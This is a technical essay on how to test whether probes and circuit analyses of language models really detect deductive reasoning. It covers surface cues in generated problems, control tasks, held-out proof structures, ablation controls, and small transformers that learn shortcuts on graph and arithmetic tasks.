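Suppose a probe has to tell which statements a proof uses. Several regularities can help it even if the model does no deduction:

- Position: if a program writes the premises first and then adds the distractors, the used statements are always at the top. Language models keep track of word order, so a probe can pick this up from their activations.
- Sentence template: distractors may come from fewer templates than the premises, or contain "not" more often.
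- Shared words: premises often mention the person or the adjective in the query.
- Length: if most proofs need rules with two conditions and most distractor rules have one, the longer rules are usually the used ones.
- Repeated structures: a test problem may have the same proof and distractors as a training problem under different names.

Shared words are the hardest of these to avoid. Suppose there are 100 problems with 16 statements each, and each proof uses three of the statements. In 60 problems, the proof consists of a fact and two rules, such as "Anne is cold", "Cold people are quiet" and "Quiet people are smart" for the query "Anne is smart". The fact shares "Anne" with the query and the last rule shares "smart", but the middle rule shares neither. In the other 40, the proof consists of two facts about Anne and one rule about being smart, so all three share a word with the query. Used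 statements therefore share a word with the query 80 percent of the time (240 of 300), compared with an assumed 20 percent for the distractors.

| | Shares a word with the query | Shares no word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Unused | 260 | 1,040 | 1,300 |

A program that labels a statement "used" whenever it shares a word has a recall of 240/300, or 80 percent, and a precision of 240/500, or 48 percent, compared with 19 percent for picking statements at random. Its accuracy is 80 percent, slightly less than the 81 percent from labelling everything "unused", so a tester who looked only at accuracy would miss the cue.

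Many probing studies instead report the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In this example, a classifier that only checks for a shared word gets 0.8, so a probe with the same AUC might be detecting only the shared word.

To remove the cue, the generator has to produce more distractors about Anne and about being smart. If 80 percent of the distractors also share a word, precision falls to 240/1,280, or 19 percent, the same as picking at random.

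### Shuffled premises and random labels

The simplest control is to put the statements of every problem in random order, so that a statement's position no longer predicts whether the proof uses it. Shuffling doesn't help with written reasoning, where the steps have a natural order. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies this kind of reasoning with probes that predict whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when researchers insert it into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing where in the chain a state came from.

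The study uses two controls. One gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between a state and its label. All 50 probes at the study's main layers scored higher than the second control, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they had learned more than position.

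The second control would also work for other cues. In the example above, a tester could shuffle the "used" labels separately among the statements that share a word with the query and among those that don't. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still use the shared words, so if a probe trained on the real labels did better, the improvement would have to come from something else.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced random labels for another purpose, which was to measure how much a probe can memorize. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the internal values of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing words. They call the difference between the two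 accuracies selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech, % correct | Random labels, % correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes score about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorizing. Considering selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks best. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

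For deduction problems, a tester could give each distinct sentence a random "used" or "unused" label that stays the same in every problem. RuleTaker's eight names and fourteen adjectives allow only 112 facts of the form "Anne is cold", so a flexible probe could easily memorize all their labels.

High selectivity doesn't rule out a cue from the generator. A probe that relies on words shared with the query would do well on the real labels and no better than guessing on the random ones, so it would look very selective. Low selectivity is ambiguous too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5 percent on random labels, although another test had suggested that it learned little by itself. It probably scored this high because the model's internal values make each word easy to identify, which helps with any task that depends on word identity. *Information-Theoretic Probing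 for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that control tasks reward pure memorization, unlike real language tasks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. Selectivity is a useful check on a probe's flexibility, but it can't replace a check for cues.

### What the text alone reveals

A tester can measure the surface cues directly by training a classifier on features of the text alone, such as each statement's position, length, template and number of words shared with the query. The model's internal values are informative only to the extent that a probe on them outperforms this classifier.

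Putting the query last in the prompt provides another check. Most language models process text from left to right, so their internal values for the premises can't depend on a query that comes later. A probe that uses only those values to predict which premises the proof needs must be relying on patterns in how the generator builds problems. To look for the proof itself, the tester has to probe the values or attention weights at the query or later.

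Asking several queries about the same text removes most of the cues. If the proofs use each sentence equally often, a sentence's position, template and length can't predict whether a particular query needs it. Words shared with the query can still be a cue, so the generator has to balance those.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, each representing one type of reasoning: deductive, inductive or abductive (finding the best explanation for some observations). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. But each label came from a different benchmark, and the benchmarks also differed in topic, style and number of answer options, any of which the probe could have used to tell them apart.

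Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted everything that the source benchmark, number of options and response length could predict. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 percent, which is chance level, and they conclude that the probe had detected only format.

That conclusion is too strong. Each type of reasoning has its own source benchmark, so subtracting the effect of the benchmark also subtracts the effect of the reasoning type. A linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model represented the three types of reasoning perfectly. The experiment shows that the design can't separate format from reasoning, which is still a good reason not to trust the original 100 percent accuracy.

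They also tried to change how the model reasoned by pushing its activations from one type toward another. This restored accuracy in 40.0 percent of cases, compared with 31.7 percent for pushes in random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen direction, which gives *p* = (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. With so few directions, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

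A generator can use the same program, templates and vocabulary for every label, so that a probe can't separate the labels by format.

### Holding out whole structures

Researchers usually choose a probe's test problems at random. If a generator writes each proof structure in several vocabularies, a random split puts versions of the same structure in both the training and test sets. Suppose there are 30 structures in 20 vocabularies each, and a random 80 percent of the 600 problems go into training. Each test problem then shares its structure with 19 others, and the chance that none of those is in the training set is less than one in a trillion.

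In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on PrOntoQA, whose proofs are simple chains. The probe predicted the final answer, true or false, from the model's state at the end of each step in written solutions of up to 16 steps. They split the data randomly. Every step of a solution has the same label, so unless the split keeps all the steps of a problem together, the probe can recognize a problem from training and repeat its label.

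The probes scored 91.7 percent for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and Gemma 2 9B, and 91.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. Such similar scores across three models suggest that the probes relied on something in the problems, such as repeated material or an uneven mix of labels. Late in a solution, the text may also nearly state the answer, so a probe could read it from there.

The models differed greatly in how they used the written steps, but their probe scores did not reflect this difference. Ye, Wong and colleagues changed one step, for example from "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus", cut off the rest of the solution, and measured how far the correct answer led the alternatives. The lead shrank by 84 percent for DeepSeek-Coder and 21 percent for Llama, but grew by 52 percent for Gemma, which solved 99 percent of the original problems. Cutting off the later steps may account for part of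 these changes.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, held out whole structures instead. Their data covered the 30 structures described above, each with 8 to 16 steps, in 20 subject areas. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from the premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were correct, and each of the others had one small change that made it wrong.

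The model answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent. A linear probe on layer 18 nevertheless distinguished correct from altered conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The probe was trained on 29 structures and tested on the remaining one, with each of the 30 held out in turn. The AUC was at least 0.90 for every structure, so the result doesn't depend on having seen a similar proof. The test problems did share their subject areas with the training problems. This is a minor concern, because each area had equal numbers of correct and altered conclusions, but a stricter test would hold out one structure and one subject area together, leaving 29 × 19 = 551 problems for training each time.

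Villuri and colleagues also ran text-only checks. The number of words shared by the premises and the conclusion gave an AUC of 0.759, and a general-purpose text encoder gave 0.642. The language model's activations still gave an AUC of 0.817 with the premises removed and 0.828 with premises from another problem. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion alone, perhaps because the altered conclusions tended to be less plausible.

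The size of this effect depended on the type of change to the conclusion. For added negations, the probe scored 0.933 with the conclusion alone. When the change only swapped two roles, it scored 0.592 with the conclusion alone and 0.915 with the full problem. This gap is good evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

This result is weaker evidence that the model had followed an 8-step proof, because a rule often ends with the final conclusion almost word for word. A model could notice that two roles in the conclusion are swapped by comparing it with that rule, without checking whether the rule applies.

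A second task removed this possibility. An ant moves around a grid according to a list of instructions, and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. The positions in the false statements were correct answers to other problems, so the statement alone gave an AUC of exactly 0.5. The probe reached 0.704 for paths of two or three moves and 0.581 for paths of four to six. Since matching phrases no longer helped, these scores are some evidence of short computations in this small model and very little evidence of longer ones.

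Unlike most probing studies, Villuri and colleagues also measured how much more probability the model gave to "yes" than to "no". This difference alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, even though the model always favoured "yes". Requiring a larger lead before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In Qwen3-8B, the probe was barely better than the model's own output (0.989 against 0.980). A tester who only wants to know whether a model can distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones may therefore not need a probe.

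### A second sampler

A probe can pass all these checks and still depend on a pattern nobody thought of. To look for one, a tester can train the probe on problems from one sampler and test it on problems from another. The rule-first and label-first samplers from the earlier section would be a good pair, because some cues, such as how often the query's adjective appears, help predict the label in one but hardly in the other. A probe that relied on such a cue should do much worse on the other sampler's problems.

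A drop in probe accuracy would still have two possible explanations. The probe may have learned a pattern specific to the first sampler, or the model may solve the two kinds of problem differently. Training a new probe on problems from the second sampler helps distinguish these. If the new probe does well and its text-only baseline doesn't, the model encodes the information for those problems too, but in a different form.

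### Intervening on the model

Even if a probe works on every sampler, researchers have to intervene on the model to show that the model uses the information the probe detects. They must also compare the intervention with similar random changes, because damaging any part of a model may worsen its performance.

The circuit study by Nguyen and colleagues, published in May 2026, includes such a comparison. They used generated problems with single letters to locate attention heads for choosing premises and rules, and then disabled those heads. As a control, they disabled the same share of randomly chosen heads, about 3 percent, in three separate runs. On the generated problems, disabling the selected heads reduced the accuracy of individual reasoning steps to nearly zero in all four models, a far larger drop than in the control. Phi-4's accuracy fell to 44.6 percent on PrOntoQA, which has two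 possible answers, and to 29.2 percent on ProofWriter, which has three. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy to guessing.

The selected heads therefore matter for problems with different words and from different samplers, which is a stronger result than a probe trained and tested on one generator could give. However, all the prompts asked for solutions in the same notation, so it is unknown whether the result holds for other formats. Disabling all the selected heads also lowered scores on the general knowledge test MMLU more than disabling random heads did, so at least some of the selected heads aren't specific to deduction. The selected heads were concentrated in certain parts of the network, so drawing the random heads from the same layers would be a closer control.

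### Small models trained on generated graphs

Researchers can be surer about what a model learned if they train it themselves on generated problems. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model to find paths in trees. Each problem listed the links of a random 16-node binary tree in shuffled order, and the model had to write the path from the root to a given leaf. This is like proving a query from rules that each have one condition. After training on 150,000 trees, the model solved 99.7 percent of 15,000 new ones.

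The researchers found that the model starts at the goal and moves up the tree one link per layer. The first layer combines the two ends of each link. A probe could barely identify the links from the values before that layer (F1 of 0.11) but identified them perfectly from the values after it. This comparison is a useful control because the same probe failed on the same problems when the model hadn't yet combined the information.

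To test whether the model uses this method, they replaced the output of one attention head with its output on a different tree. They chose the second tree so that the node the head was supposed to have found was the same in both. If the head carries only that information, the replacement shouldn't matter. They measured the result as

share recovered = (*L*_replaced − *L*_random) / (*L*_model − *L*_random)

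where *L* is the prediction error and *L*_random is the error from guessing. The result was close to 100 percent for paths of up to five links, which is strong evidence for the proposed method.

On longer paths, the model computes several pieces of the path in parallel and joins them. It also favours next nodes that aren't dead ends, a guess that works well here because long paths have fewer branches in these trees. A different sampler could make this guess much less reliable.

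The main method also depends on the trees. Every node in a tree has only one parent, so moving up from the goal never requires a choice. Ma and Sojoudi point out that finding a path in a tree therefore involves little real search. In a general network, or in a theory where several rules have the same conclusion, the model would have to consider alternatives. Brinkmann and colleagues also examined the mechanism only on trees whose links were listed in order from the leaves to the root, although they trained the model on shuffled lists.

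*Spectral Journey* (2025) found that models trained to find the shortest path in a network relied on distances between learned representations of the links instead of moving one link per layer. The sampler and the exact task can therefore influence which method a model learns, even when both tasks amount to finding a path.

The most direct test of different samplers comes from *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, whose method of merging sets of reachable points appeared in the section on mandatory steps. The researchers trained one model on each of three kinds of network:

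- Simple random networks, in which the model rarely has to look more than one or two links ahead.
- Star-shaped networks, with several chains leading out from the starting point.
- Balanced networks, designed to remove shortcuts and to need each amount of lookahead equally often.

The model trained on simple random networks often failed when it had to look five links ahead, although its training data contained some such cases. The model trained on star networks did reasonably well on balanced networks but less well on simple random ones. The model trained on balanced networks was nearly perfect on all three kinds.

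They then looked for the merging method in the balanced-trained models, using 2,000 new problems from both the simple and the balanced samplers, and found it in almost every case. To check that the analysis doesn't detect the method in every network, they ran it on an untrained one and didn't find the method there. The method persists when the sampler changes, but it extends only slightly beyond the lookahead used in training. A model trained with up to 12 links of lookahead could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing longer. One reason is that it didn't always merge the largest sets available, because the training problems never required it to.

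### When the data teach a shortcut

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* how the choice of training problems can lead a model to a shortcut. They trained a two-layer transformer on random networks of 20 points to decide which points are connected, directly or through other points. It was nearly perfect on new networks from the same sampler, but almost never got every answer right on a network made of two separate chains of ten points.

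They prove that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve this task if no shortest path is longer than 3^*L* links, and that it can fail on longer ones (assuming none of its weights are negative). Two layers are therefore enough for nine links, the length of the chains. The ordinary two-layer transformer had the same limit in their experiments, so it failed on the chains for some other reason.

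This happened because some training networks contained paths too long for the model to handle, and it could reduce its errors on those only by guessing. A good guess is that two points are connected if each has many links. This guess is usually right in random networks, but it fails when a network has separate, tightly linked groups.

When Ye, Fu and colleagues removed the networks with longer paths from the training data, the same kind of model learned a method that also worked on the two chains. But a model trained only on very short paths failed on longer ones that it should have been able to handle. This suggests that adding deeper generated proofs to the training data can make a small model reason worse if it has to answer without writing out the steps.

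In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that premise order can have a similar effect. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on short calculations such as "a = 3 + 4, b = a + 2", with all results taken modulo 23. The model had to give the final value without writing intermediate results. To prevent it from reusing memorized results, they excluded test problems that shared a longer series of steps with a training problem, even under different variable names.

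When the steps always appeared in the right order, the model solved every problem with up to five steps, the longest in its training data. It also solved 99 percent of those with six steps and nearly 90 percent with seven. Lin and colleagues replaced the model's internal values and showed that it computed each intermediate result and passed it to the next step. When they blocked the model from using anything before the current step, it could no longer solve the problems.

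When trained on shuffled steps, the model learned to combine the numbers directly. This works for "a = 3 + 4, b = a + 2", because 3 + 4 + 2 is 9 in any order. It fails for "a = 3 + 4, b = 9 − a", where the correct answer is 2 but adding the numbers with the signs in front of them gives 3 + 4 + 9 = 16. Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in leading language models of early 2025 when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

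Testers can still shuffle the premises in problems they give to a finished model, because this removes a cue from the probe without changing what the model has learned. Shuffling the training data can change which method the model learns, though not always for the worse, since Brinkmann and colleagues also shuffled their data and still found a step-by-step method. A mechanism found in a model trained on ordered premises may therefore not exist in one trained on shuffled premises, even if the logic is the same.

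### From small models to pretrained ones

*A Implies B* (2024) compares small models trained for one task with general language models. Its problems have two rules and three facts, for example "A or B implies C", "D implies E", "A is true", "B is false" and "D is true". The model must find the value of C or E and give a short proof. Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B wrote correct proofs for 70 to 86 percent of the problems, although the researchers tested the two smaller models only on the easier version with "or".

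The researchers changed the query from C to E, which requires a different rule and different facts, and copied the output of individual attention heads from one version to the other. In all three models, they found four groups of heads. One group finds the relevant rule, another passes that information on, a third looks up the facts, and the last selects the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, a head from the first group placed over 85 percent of its attention on the conclusion of the correct rule. The researchers also replaced everything outside these groups to test whether the groups alone could produce the answer.

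Most of this activity started only after the model had processed the query, so a probe on the premises would have missed it. This fits the earlier point about where to place a probe.

The researchers also swapped the positions of the two rules and changed the truth values of the facts, so the heads don't just respond to fixed places in the text. But every problem had five variables and the same basic structure, with at most one inference step. The experiment doesn't show whether the same four groups of heads would be enough for a longer proof.

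Three-layer models trained only on these problems had nearly perfect scores, higher than those of the language models. Unlike the language models, they used overlapping parts of the network to look up facts and write the proof. A method found in a small model is therefore only a hypothesis about how a large one works, even when both solve the same problems.
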